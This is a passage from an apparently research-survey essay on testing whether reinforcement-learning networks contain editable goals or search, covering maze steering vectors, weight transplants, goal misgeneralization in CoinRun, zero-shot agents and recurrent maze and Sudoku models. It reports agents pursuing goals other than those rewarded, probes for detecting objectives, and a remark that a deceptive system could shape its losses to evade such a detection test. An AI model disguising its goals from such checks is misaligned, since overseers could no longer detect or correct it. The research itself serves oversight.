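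The goal might instead lie in the weights, so he looked there next. He trained copies of the agent for a further 50 million steps, each on a single new reward, such as one for killing cows, making torches, gathering coal or placing stone on water, while penalising large changes to the weights. He then copied only the most-changed weights from each retrained agent into the original and measured how well it did on the new reward over 1,000 episodes. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to match the retrained one.

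The transplanted weights seem to correspond to particular goals. When Bush repeated the extra training five times on the same reward, with different random episodes, the five sets of most-changed weights shared many weights, while five random sets of 25,000 would share essentially none. The sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons also overlapped heavily, which makes sense because the two tasks need similar skills. When he transplanted the weights for two goals at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

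Bush described what he had found as "goal-conditioned reflexes". A reflex here is an immediate association between a situation and an action, such as mining coal whenever coal is near. Extra training on coal may just strengthen the reflexes that involve coal. Unlike a goal-conditioned policy, Bush's agent receives no goal as an input. What it pursues depends on how strongly its weights favour some reflexes over others, so it is closer to a collection of heuristics with adjustable relative strengths.

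He considered another interpretation, that the transplanted weights evaluate actions against different goals, but called his results inconclusive on this point. He still thought long-range planning was unlikely. Each goal had its own set of weights, and he found no common set that he could retarget to an arbitrary goal. If the agent ran a single search with its goal stored in one place, training on any new reward might be expected to change mostly that place.

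The transplants are also weaker evidence of a goal input than the partial maze result, although Bush changed behaviour more completely. He had to train an agent on the new reward before he could copy its weights, and that training could have taught it new habits as well as a new goal. The maze result came from an activation edit, which adds no training, so any skill the agent showed in reaching the new target must already have been in the network.

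### Goals and beliefs

When the maze results first appeared, a reader asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might simply encode where the cheese is. The reader pointed out that when the cheese moves, the mouse's model of the cheese's location should change. On this view, the edit gives the mouse a false belief about where the cheese is and leaves its goal unchanged.

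Paul Colognese, an alignment researcher, has analysed two imaginary agents that help to explain the difficulty. One is a thermostat with a target temperature T*. It takes the room temperature T and computes

h₁ = max(0, T* − T) and h₂ = max(0, T − T*).

The thermostat turns on the radiator if h₁ is at least as large as h₂ and the air conditioning otherwise. Let T* be 20 degrees. If someone adds 5 to every reading before it reaches the formulas for h₁ and h₂, the thermostat cools the room to a true temperature of 15. Lowering T* to 15 has the same effect, because T* − (T + 5) = (T* − 5) − T. Nobody could tell from the thermostat's behaviour whether the edit had falsified the readings or changed the target.

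Colognese's other agent finds its way through a maze to a yellow star by search. It simulates the outcome of every plan up to a certain length and scores each outcome by

V = −(|x_mouse − x_star| + |y_mouse − y_star|),

which is highest, at 0, when the mouse is on the star. Overwriting the star's coordinates would give this agent a false belief, and it would walk to an empty square. If the maze also contains a red gem, someone could instead exchange the weights in V that read the star's coordinates with those that read the gem's. The agent would then have correct information about the whole maze and would go to the gem.

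This second agent also shows how an activation edit can miss a real search. Its activations contain the positions of the star and the gem, but nothing in them marks the star as the target, because that preference is in the weights of V. A probe for the current goal would find nothing, and steering with the probe's vector would presumably fail, as it did in Craftax, even though the agent explicitly compares plans. Bush's negative result is therefore stronger evidence against an editable goal in the activations than against search.

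Mini and colleagues themselves found some evidence that their edits acted on what the mouse perceives. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and called the difference a cheese vector. Subtracting this vector at every later step made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the vector did almost nothing, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese lay within about two squares of the same position. If the vector represented a general desire for cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more often, and it should have worked in any maze. Both results instead fit the idea that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one place. In a few mazes, however, the mouse behaved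 differently after the subtraction than it did when the maze had no cheese, so hiding the cheese is not the whole effect.

The offsets in Heist raise the same question. If a positive offset makes the activations look like those of a later stage, the agent may go to the green key because the network is computing as though the agent had already taken the blue one. The agent's order of preference would then be unchanged.

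The maze researchers replied that they counted changes to where the mouse "thinks the cheese is" as part of retargeting it. They used the motivation to seek cheese as shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a target that normally moves with the cheese. One of them added that several channels encode the cheese's position but seem to encourage pursuit under slightly different conditions, which would be odd if each only recorded a location. The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to ordinary computation, but doubted that editing beliefs would give control over a more capable agent, because no false belief about an object's location reliably produces behaviour like "put the red balls in the blue basket", particularly in an agent that makes complicated plans. The researchers agreed, and said they were mainly interested in how networks come to have motivations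 at all.

Probes do not reliably identify a network's goal. In work on detecting AI systems' objectives, researchers trained probes on three maze networks: one that goes to the cheese, one that goes to the top right, and one with random weights. In the middle and later layers, the cheese's position was easiest to decode from the network that goes to the cheese. When the maze also contained a red gem, which that network ignores, the gem's position was about as easy to decode from it as from the network with random weights. Such comparisons could help an overseer who already has a short list of possible targets. But a network that avoids cheese also needs to track it, and the researchers acknowledged that their method could not tell "go to the cheese" from "avoid the cheese". It also failed to identify the goal of going to the top right, because all three networks tracked that corner. The researchers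 defined an objective as the criterion an agent uses to select its actions, and counted the target's location as part of it, so their definition includes much of what readers would call belief.

A control that separates the two needs a second task in which the agent uses the same fact for a different purpose. Suppose an agent is told in each maze either to fetch the cheese or to fetch a gem while avoiding the cheese. An experimenter finds an edit that sends the agent away from the cheese under the first instruction, then applies the same edit under the second.

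| What the edit changes | Told to fetch the cheese | Told to fetch the gem and avoid the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded position of the cheese | Walks to the false position | Walks to the gem, keeping clear of the false position |
| Goal, from cheese to gem | Walks to the gem | Walks to the gem, keeping clear of the real cheese |

The experimenter can also keep the edit fixed and move the gem. An agent whose goal has changed should follow the gem to its new position, while an agent with a false belief about the cheese should still go to the place the edit specifies. This control would not work on Mini and colleagues' network, which learned one task with one object and used the cheese's position for nothing else. The network is much like the thermostat in this respect, and the question of whether channel 55 holds a belief or a goal may have no definite answer.

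Another way to isolate the goal is to compare two networks that differ in almost nothing else. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes a small agent that picks up keys in a 4 × 4 room. Training alternated between phases in which the agent earned a reward of nearly 1 for a purple key and phases in which it earned that reward for a blue key, with 0.1 for any other colour. By the end of most phases the agent averaged between 0.9 and 0.95 on the current goal, although at the beginning of training it had needed more than one whole phase to reach that level. The rooms were of the same kind throughout, so copies of the network saved at the end of a purple phase and a blue phase should know the same things about rooms and differ mainly in what they pursue. The author took the quick switching as a sign of a separate goal component and hoped to edit it so that the agent would pursue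 a yellow key, which had never been the goal in training, or, failing that, to move the component from one copy into the other. The author had not yet made either edit. The agent might also have switched quickly by relearning a few habits each time, much as Bush's agent could change its behaviour with a small share of new weights.

### Whether the edited network compares plans

A goal edit that passed the control would show only that the network has a usable input to goal-directed behaviour. A goal-conditioned policy also has such an input, so passing does little to distinguish search from a goal-conditioned policy, though it is evidence against a cached policy.

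The mazes that Mini and colleagues used make this limitation worse because they contain no loops. Only one direct route leads to each square, so the mouse never has to compare routes. It only has to tell, at each fork, which branch contains the target. A network trained on 100,000 mazes might learn to do this well for targets near the top right and badly elsewhere, which would explain why the edits worked so much better near the usual route. But a search with heuristics that suit the top right would show the same pattern.

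Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner in about 5,000 mazes. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped the prediction even after they accounted for the number of steps. An agent that compared the lengths of the two routes would need only the number of steps, so this result suggests that the mouse responds partly to how near the cheese looks in the picture. The researchers were more cautious about the effect of straight-line distance than about the effect of steps.

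An agent that uses successor features would also pass a goal edit, since overwriting its list of what each room is worth has the same effect as the reward change in the two-door building. To distinguish it from search, an experimenter could make the edit and swap the corridors at the same time, so that door L leads to room 2, now worth 20. A search that receives the new layout takes door L and collects 20, while the successor-feature agent, whose forecasts are based on the old layout, takes door R and collects 10. A goal-conditioned policy trained on both layouts would also take door L, so the experimenter would have to use layouts that were not used in training.

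## Pursuing goals that were absent from training

An experimenter who can't edit a network's activations, or doesn't know which ones to edit, can still test whether the network can pursue new goals. The experimenter holds out some goals, trains the agent on the rest, and then gives it the held-out goals at run time through a picture, an instruction or a reward function. The weights must stay fixed during the test, because further training could teach the agent a separate habit for each new goal.

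The agent's score on held-out goals means little without two comparisons. Its score on trained goals shows how much competence it had to lose, and the score of an agent that ignores the goal shows how much success is possible without following it. Suppose a delivery robot reaches 80% of its trained destinations and 70% of the held-out ones, but also passes through a given destination 65% of the time when told to go somewhere else, because its usual route crosses most of the building. The instruction then adds 15 points on trained goals and 5 on new ones, so the robot has kept a third of its ability to follow instructions, rather than the seven eighths implied by the raw scores.

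### Competence aimed at the wrong goal

The goal-ignoring comparison matters because a skilful agent can still disregard the goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for.

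Nobody had specified the end of the level as a goal. In training, running right and reaching the coin earned the same reward, so the reward could not teach the agent to prefer one to the other. Success rates in the new levels can also hide the problem, because an agent running right often bumps into the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. If a perfect agent would collect every coin, the trained agent closed only 8% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and the paper suggests that even this could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues measured their own baseline by making the coin invisible and counting how often an agent would have touched it by accident.

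Changing the level can show what goal such an agent pursues. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent went through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". The critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change those values. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though they needed only half of the keys.

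None of this requires search. An agent could run right and jump over obstacles using heuristics alone, and Langosco and colleagues say that their results do not demonstrate a learned optimization process. They propose a measure of goal-directedness that compares how probable a path is for an agent pursuing some reward with how probable it is for an arbitrary, unoptimized policy. In a small grid, the measure assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the wrong square was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that got stuck. The measure can distinguish an agent pursuing the wrong goal from one pursuing no goal, but it uses only behaviour, so a good enough set of heuristics would score as highly as a planner.

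### Three grades of novelty

A held-out goal may be a new location, a new combination of known goals, or a new kind of goal. Each can overlap with training in a different way.

New goal locations are the easiest to test and usually the weakest evidence of search. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a CoinRun level later found coins anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. A goal-conditioned policy can reach coins in new positions without comparing routes, by learning which direction the coin is from the agent. Mazes are a harder test because the right first step may lead away from the target. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a region at the top right of a maze and enlarged the region step by step. As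 the region grew, the agent got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it kept relying on location instead of the cheese until the region was quite large.

A location can also be held out too strictly. If the agent has never entered the north wing of a building, it has no model of how the corridors there connect, so even a real search would fail. The fairest held-out locations are places the agent often passed through in training but never had as a destination.

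A new combination might pair a familiar start with a familiar destination for the first time, or join two known errands. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) tested a goal-conditioned policy, trained by imitation, on maze tasks that required it to stitch together pieces of its training data. The policy did moderately well in small mazes and struggled in larger ones. Success on combinations is weak evidence of search when the parts don't interact, because an agent can run one habit after the other. The parts interact when the best way to do the first depends on the second. For example, a shopper who needs only milk should go to the nearest shop that sells it, while one who needs milk and bread may do better at a shop further away that sells both. An agent that has only bought one item at a time, and that alternates between known errands, will go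 to the nearest shop with milk even when the further shop is better.

The most impressive result would be an agent pursuing a new kind of goal, such as making as little noise as possible when it has only ever travelled to places. But the experimenter has to express the goal through the agent's goal input, and an input that can express noise probably gained that ability in training. If the input can't express the goal, even a perfect planner would fail, so the agent's failure is little evidence about whether it can search. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a humanoid robot controller that accepts goals as target movements or reward functions. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that the network that encodes those rewards receives only the state of the robot's own body, so it can't represent a reward for moving a cube or opening a door.

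### Agents that reach new goals without planning

Many agents pass such tests although their designers did not build in search. The clearest cases use forward-backward representations, which turn a new reward into a short vector and then pick actions from stored forecasts. This is called zero-shot reinforcement learning, a slightly misleading term because the agent does no further training but still needs a collection of situations labelled with the new reward to compute the vector. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) compared several such methods on a standard set of simulated control tasks. With good exploration data, forward-backward representations reached 85% of the performance of conventional reinforcement learning that was given the rewards.

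Some of that performance may need very little learning about goals. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) includes a control that uses features from an untrained network. On a simulated two-legged walker, this control scored 392 at standing, which is 43% of the 918 that forward-backward representations scored. At running it scored 75 against 381, or 20%, so running is the better test of whether an agent has learned something it can redirect.

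In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) scaled the method up to a simulated human body. They trained an agent without any of the test rewards, using a second training signal to push it to move like the people in 8,902 motion-capture recordings. They then tested it on maximising 45 rewards, adopting 50 poses and reproducing 990 held-out recorded motions, and compared it with specialist agents trained separately on each task.

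| Task at run time | Number | Zero-shot agent | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise a reward (average return) | 45 | 152 | 250 |
| Reach a pose (success rate) | 50 | 48% | 98% |
| Track a held-out motion (success rate) | 990 | 83% | 94% |

The agent tracked held-out motions as well as training motions, at 83% for both. The held-out motions were a tenth of the same collection, so they probably resembled the training motions closely and were only mildly novel. The agent did worse on tasks very unlike the recorded motions, such as movements on the ground. Enlarging it from 25 million to 288 million parameters raised its performance on reward tasks from 61% to 72% of specialist performance.

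The researchers also ran a conventional planner that didn't need a learned model of the body. It beat the zero-shot agent by 18% on the 45 rewards and reached 73% of the poses. But it took at least 30 minutes to run a 300-step episode, while the zero-shot agent took 12 seconds, only about two of which were spent acting. Judged by reward scores alone, the two systems look fairly similar, though the planner searches at every step and the zero-shot agent doesn't search at all.

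Goal-conditioned agents can also reach destinations much further away than any they trained on. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that learns a distance d between any two states and always takes the action that brings it closest to its goal. They require the learned distance to satisfy the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g),

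so that going from s to g can't be longer than going by way of some waypoint w. They proved that if such an agent acts optimally for every pair of states less than some distance c apart, it acts optimally for every pair. The proof works by doubling. A trip of length 2c has a halfway point, the agent takes the same action for the far goal as for the halfway point, and it already knows how to reach that. Repeating the step gives trips of 4c, 8c and so on.

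The agent in this proof never looks for a halfway point when it runs, because training with the constraint on distances made that step unnecessary. The result also requires the agent to be competent at short trips everywhere, so it covers new pairs of familiar places, but not places the agent has never seen. Myers and colleagues call a policy "planning invariant" if it does as well when aimed directly at a distant goal as when a planner gives it waypoints. If waypoints help a lot, the agent was not combining short trips into a full route by itself. If they don't help, it may be searching, or it may have learned distances that make search unnecessary.

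Agents that act on stored forecasts have more trouble with changes of layout, as the two-door building showed. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) built a grid of 81 coloured cells, each with its own reward, where the agent must find the best cell and stay there. They could shuffle both the cells and the rewards, and they held out some layouts and some rewards separately. Agents based on stored forecasts handled new rewards when they had trained in one fixed layout. When they trained in several layouts, their performance collapsed immediately, even before they met a held-out layout.

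The researchers largely fixed this by adding a network that infers the current layout from recent experience and passes its estimate to the agent. The agent then performed better on held-out combinations of layout and reward as the number of training combinations grew. It still picks actions from forecasts, so even passing a test on held-out layouts does not prove that it searches.

### What success on many goals guarantees

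Even if agents without search can pass, the test may still show something about what they have learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned the transition probabilities of its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities don't change over time, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and does not act at random.

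Their goals are sequences of conditions, such as "eventually reach Ash, then be in Cole at the next step", and the agent may also face a choice of sequences joined by "or". The number of conditions in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent must satisfy

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest achievable probability)

for every goal of depth up to n. The number δ, the agent's maximum regret, is 0 for a perfect agent and 1 for an agent that may fail at everything.

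The proof recovers a probability from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a mountain road out of Ash leads to Cole with probability 0.7 and otherwise, because of snow, to Birch. The agent's goal is either to turn left now and then reach Cole at most r times in ten attempts at the mountain road, or to turn right now and then reach Cole more than r times. The agent can't influence the snow, so the best it can do is bet on the likelier outcome. For r = 6, the left-hand bet wins with probability 0.35 and the right-hand bet with probability 0.65. For r = 7, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. A perfect agent therefore turns right for every r up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. An observer who knows nothing about the road can infer from this switch that the probability of reaching Cole is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts and a switch at 70, the range narrows to between 0.694 and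 0.704.

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. With δ = 0.4 it could still turn right at r = 7, since 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62, but it could not do so at r = 8. The switch then locates the probability less precisely, and Richens and colleagues show that the error in the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error limit is 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Greater depth can make up for higher regret, so an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001 also reveals the probability to within 0.07. The guarantee is poor for rare events, where an error this size could be many times larger than the probability itself.

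The result does not hold for agents that look only one step ahead. To reach Cole in one step, such an agent needs to know only which road is most likely to lead there. It makes the same choice whether the roads lead to Cole with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract useful limits on the individual probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for one-step goals.

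They also tested the recovery on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so it did not meet the theorem's condition. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

Two papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that randomize their actions or see only part of the state, so an agent can't do well by randomizing instead of learning its environment. For agents that randomize, the proof needs δ below one half. Cifuentes also shows that goals offering a choice between only two sequences are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent has to master.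 Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst-case condition with an average over goals, which is closer to what an experimenter can measure. However, the error limit then includes a term that doesn't shrink as goals get deeper. If average regret is 0.1, the limit never falls below about 0.1.

None of these theorems shows that the agent searches. Richens and colleagues say that theirs proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The bets require little planning. Once the agent has made its first turn, the best behaviour for every r is to drive back to Ash and try the mountain road again. To succeed, the agent must know how likely the outcomes are and how to return to Ash, and a goal-conditioned policy could store both.

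An agent's successor forecasts can contain a transition model that the agent never uses. If M holds an agent's exact forecasts for every state under one policy, an observer can recover that policy's one-step transitions by computing T = (I + γM)⁻¹M. The successor-feature agent in the two-door building never does this calculation, although its forecasts contain enough information to reconstruct the layout it learned.

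The theorems do not establish what an agent has learned about transitions that are irrelevant to the goals it can handle. Nayebi notes that no result of this type can show that an agent distinguishes between states when its goals do not require it to. Applying such a theorem to a real network therefore requires testing the agent's competence on multi-step goals that depend on the transitions in question. Good average performance on destinations the agent can reach by habit is not enough.

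## Computation that grows with the difficulty of the problem

In the humanoid experiments, a planner and a zero-shot agent earned fairly similar rewards, but the planner needed far more computation time. A search considers more possibilities on harder problems, while a cached policy does the same arithmetic on every input. An experimenter can therefore give a network increasingly hard problems and measure whether it needs more computation to solve them.

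### Measuring difficulty and computation

The definition of difficulty must not depend on the network, because if "hard" meant that the network was slow, every network would pass. For route finding, the experimenter can use the length of the shortest route, or the number of places that a reference algorithm examines before reaching the destination. A common reference is breadth-first search, which examines everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses it to find the shortest solutions for 10,817 puzzles of four kinds, whose size the experimenter can increase.

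A search may examine many more places than the solution has steps. On an open grid, 220 other squares lie within ten moves of any given square, and a breadth-first search that takes them one at a time may examine nearly all of them to find a target ten moves away. A network that has separate units for each square, and passes a signal to neighbouring squares at each layer, needs only ten layers. Its computation time grows with the length of the route, not the number of squares. Testing which of several measures of difficulty best predicts a network's behaviour therefore gives a clue to its algorithm.

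Ratings based on human performance are less useful. The chess puzzles in one standard test set are ranked by how well people did on them, and people may find a puzzle hard because the winning move looks odd, even if checking that move takes little calculation.

Three measurements of computation are common:

- A recurrent network applies the same layers over and over, so the experimenter can run it for extra steps and plot its accuracy at each level of difficulty. If it searches, accuracy on harder problems should take longer to rise.
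- The experimenter can also decode an answer after every step and record when it becomes correct and stays correct. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) describes such a procedure for a network trained with four cycles of recursion, which the experimenters ran for up to six.
- A network of fixed depth can't run for longer. In this case the experimenter trains a probe on each layer, or applies the network's own output stage to the activations of earlier layers, and looks for the first layer at which the answer is readable.

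### Comparing loss on easy and hard inputs

Eric Neyman suggested a test that requires no access to the inside of the network. It compares the network's loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce, on a task's easy inputs and on those that require real optimisation. A network that has learned an optimisation algorithm would plausibly do about as well on both, while one that hasn't should do worse on the hard inputs. Neyman did not know whether the test would work beyond toy mathematical problems.

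A search that can compare only a limited number of candidates fails the test. If the limit is a thousand, the network will do well when there are five hundred candidates and badly when there are a million, which looks like a heuristic breaking down. Conversely, a good heuristic may work equally well at every level of difficulty. In an open field, an agent that always walks towards its target reaches one 500 metres away as reliably as one 5 metres away. A network that searches for the wrong goal may also have a high loss on both easy and hard inputs.

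One commenter proposed looking at the distribution of a network's losses. If the network generates n candidates and keeps the best, its loss should be distributed like the smallest of n random draws, which might have a recognisable shape. But if losses follow an exponential distribution, with density λe^(−λx), the smallest of n draws has density nλe^(−nλx), which is also exponential. The searching network would then look like an ordinary network whose average loss is n times lower. The commenter also pointed out that a system capable of deliberate deception could arrange its losses to look ordinary.

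### Recurrent networks that solve larger problems than they trained on

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on easy problems, then tested them on harder ones and let them run for more steps. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes could solve 13 × 13 mazes this way, while even very deep networks without repeated layers could not extrapolate to harder problems.

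Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, extended this much further. Their network computes

f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x))),

where p turns the problem x into activations, r is a block of layers applied m times, and h turns the result into an answer. They trained with m no larger than 30 and increased it at test time. Earlier networks of this kind suffered from overthinking, meaning that their answers deteriorated when they ran for too long. Bansal and colleagues made two changes to prevent it. They fed the original problem into every step, which they called recall, so that the network could not lose track of it. They also trained the network to make progress from activations it had reached after a random number of steps, which discourages it from learning behaviour specific to, say, the fifth step.

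One task was to output, for each position in a string of ones and zeros, whether the number of ones so far was odd. After training on 32-bit strings, networks with both recall and the new training method solved more than 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 steps, while the older networks solved none. After training on 9 × 9 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes, compared with 83% for networks with recall alone. They also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel. One network solved an 801 × 801 maze in 20,000 steps, the equivalent of about 100,000 layers.

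After the network had run for 50 steps and solved a 13 × 13 maze, they also moved the end point two steps closer to the start, and the network solved the new maze within a few more steps. When they replaced its activations with those from a different maze, the network recovered and solved the maze in its input. These results are evidence that the network reads its goal from the input at every step rather than fixing it at the beginning. Moving the end point towards the start is a small change, however, since the network only has to erase the last part of a path it has already found.

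*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for overthinking. It calls a computation path independent if it ends in the same state, or the same cycle of states, wherever it starts. The rule x → (x + 1)/2 is path independent, because repeating it brings any number towards 1. The rule x → x + 1 is not, because the result depends on the start and on the number of repetitions. To measure path independence, Anil, Pokle and colleagues ran a network on one problem until it settled, then ran it on the same problem again, starting from the state in which it had settled on a different problem. They compared the two final states by the cosine of the angle between them. Networks that scored high generally kept improving with more steps, while path-dependent networks got worse once they ran for longer than in training.

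An experimenter can use path independence to judge whether a network can use extra time, but not whether it searches. Anil and colleagues' example of a path-independent process is gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function, which moves downhill to the single lowest point without comparing plans. Training also does not reliably produce recall and path independence. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) reports that networks with recall very often extrapolate poorly, and that those trained with few steps can become unstable when they run for more. It proposes limiting how much each step can amplify differences between activations.

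### An algorithm that fills in dead ends

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) examined the best of Bansal and colleagues' maze networks. With 3,000 steps, it solved every maze they gave it, up to 99 × 99. Like the network's training mazes, these had no loops. When they added loops, accuracy fell rapidly, and running the network for more than 30 steps did not help.

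The network failed in the same way as dead-end filling, a method that blocks every dead end in a maze, then the squares that become dead ends as a result, and so on. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the route from start to finish. The method never removes a loop, because a loop has no dead end, and the network didn't remove loops either. Across 143,000 mazes of many sizes, with and without loops, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases in which both were wrong.

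The network did not match dead-end filling exactly. Mazes in training always began at a dead end, and when the start could have several open neighbours, the network's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Dead-end filling would have solved those mazes, so the network had learned something close to the algorithm, with a flaw that could not show up on mazes like those in training.

*a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation FAR AI, reached the same interpretation from pictures of the network's output after each step. The author was looking for networks that plan. Later work in the same line studied a network that benefits from extra thinking steps in the puzzle game Sokoban. The author called the maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but thought its range of goals was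 too narrow to reveal much about more capable systems.

Whether this counts as retargetable search depends on the definition. It qualifies under Wentworth's, which is based on inputs and outputs, because the network accepts any start and finish in a maze without loops and returns a route. Under Sourbut's narrower definition it is not a search, because dead-end filling does not propose routes and the network, like the mouse in the cheese mazes, never has to compare them. The network still passes the difficulty test, because a maze with longer dead ends takes more rounds to fill. An experimenter could have distinguished dead-end filling from a search along the correct route by using mazes with short solutions and very long dead ends, which dead-end filling solves slowly.

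Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on mazes with a few walls removed at random. Removing only 1% of the walls greatly increased accuracy on mazes with loops. But the more loops the training mazes had, the worse the networks did on mazes larger than those in training, and their mistakes no longer matched any algorithm the researchers could identify.

The same study shows why the second measurement should use decoded answers instead of activations. On 98 of the 100 mazes of size 59 × 59, the original network's activations eventually alternated forever between two states, and on the other two they cycled in a more complicated way. The network solved all 100 mazes, but anyone waiting for its activations to stop changing would have concluded that it never finished.

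### Small recursive reasoning models

In 2025, researchers began to apply repeated computation to harder puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which uses two small networks to update its internal state repeatedly, learned to solve 55% of a set of extremely difficult Sudokus from about a thousand examples. *Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaced HRM's two networks with a single smaller one and did better. The paper does not explain why recursion helps so much more than a larger and deeper network, but suggests that it might reduce overfitting, the tendency to memorise the training examples.

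If so, the extra loops may be useful mainly during training and provide little evidence of search. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, reports similar evidence in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM's two-level structure made little difference to its score compared with a similar-sized transformer, but the outer loop that refines the answer mattered a lot, especially during training. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) retrained several of these models under matched conditions and found that extra computation at test time helps in some domains but not others.

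Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, argue that HRM's loops amount to repeated guessing. Averaged over many Sudokus, its error falls smoothly from one step to the next. On a single puzzle, the error drops quickly at first, stays flat for many steps, and then either falls abruptly to zero or never reaches it. In some failures, the network settles on a wrong answer. These wrong answers tend to have few conflicts, such as a row that contains the same digit twice, and small changes to them increase the conflicts before further changes reduce them.

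A smooth average is poor evidence that a network makes steady progress on each puzzle. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of solving the puzzle, regardless of what came before. Then 57% of puzzles are solved after eight steps and 81% after sixteen, so the average improves smoothly even though no step builds on the last. If harder puzzles have a 5% chance per step, they take 20 steps on average instead of 10, so a network that only guesses also uses more computation on harder puzzles.

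Ren and Liu found further evidence that the network guesses when they gave it more attempts. They renamed the digits in each Sudoku to create nine equivalent copies, ran the network on each and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Using ten versions of the network saved at different points in training instead raised it to 64.2%. Combining both methods with a more varied training set raised it to 96.9%. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a related method by another researcher, who ran several models and took the answer from whichever stopped first, reaching 97% on the same kind of puzzle.

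However, the flat stretches are compatible with search. A conventional Sudoku program that tries digits and backs up when it hits a contradiction may spend a long time exploring the consequences of one early mistake, then finish quickly after correcting it. Its error would stay flat and then drop suddenly. Getting stuck on a nearly correct answer is also typical of hill climbing, a search that only accepts improvements. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises conflicts. Their strongest evidence against search is that the network sometimes failed on Sudokus with a single empty cell, which any systematic search solves immediately. But adding partly solved puzzles to the training set eliminated these failures, so they may reflect a gap in training rather than how the network solves hard puzzles.

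Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, ran two TRMs for 512 steps instead of the usual 16 on 1,000 hard Sudokus. The proportion solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for one model and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the other. Of the 408 puzzles the first model had not solved by step 16, it solved 283 later, half of them after step 62. For both models, more than two thirds of the apparent failures at step 16 were unfinished computations. Once a model had found the solution, its internal state changed much less, and it rarely lost the answer.

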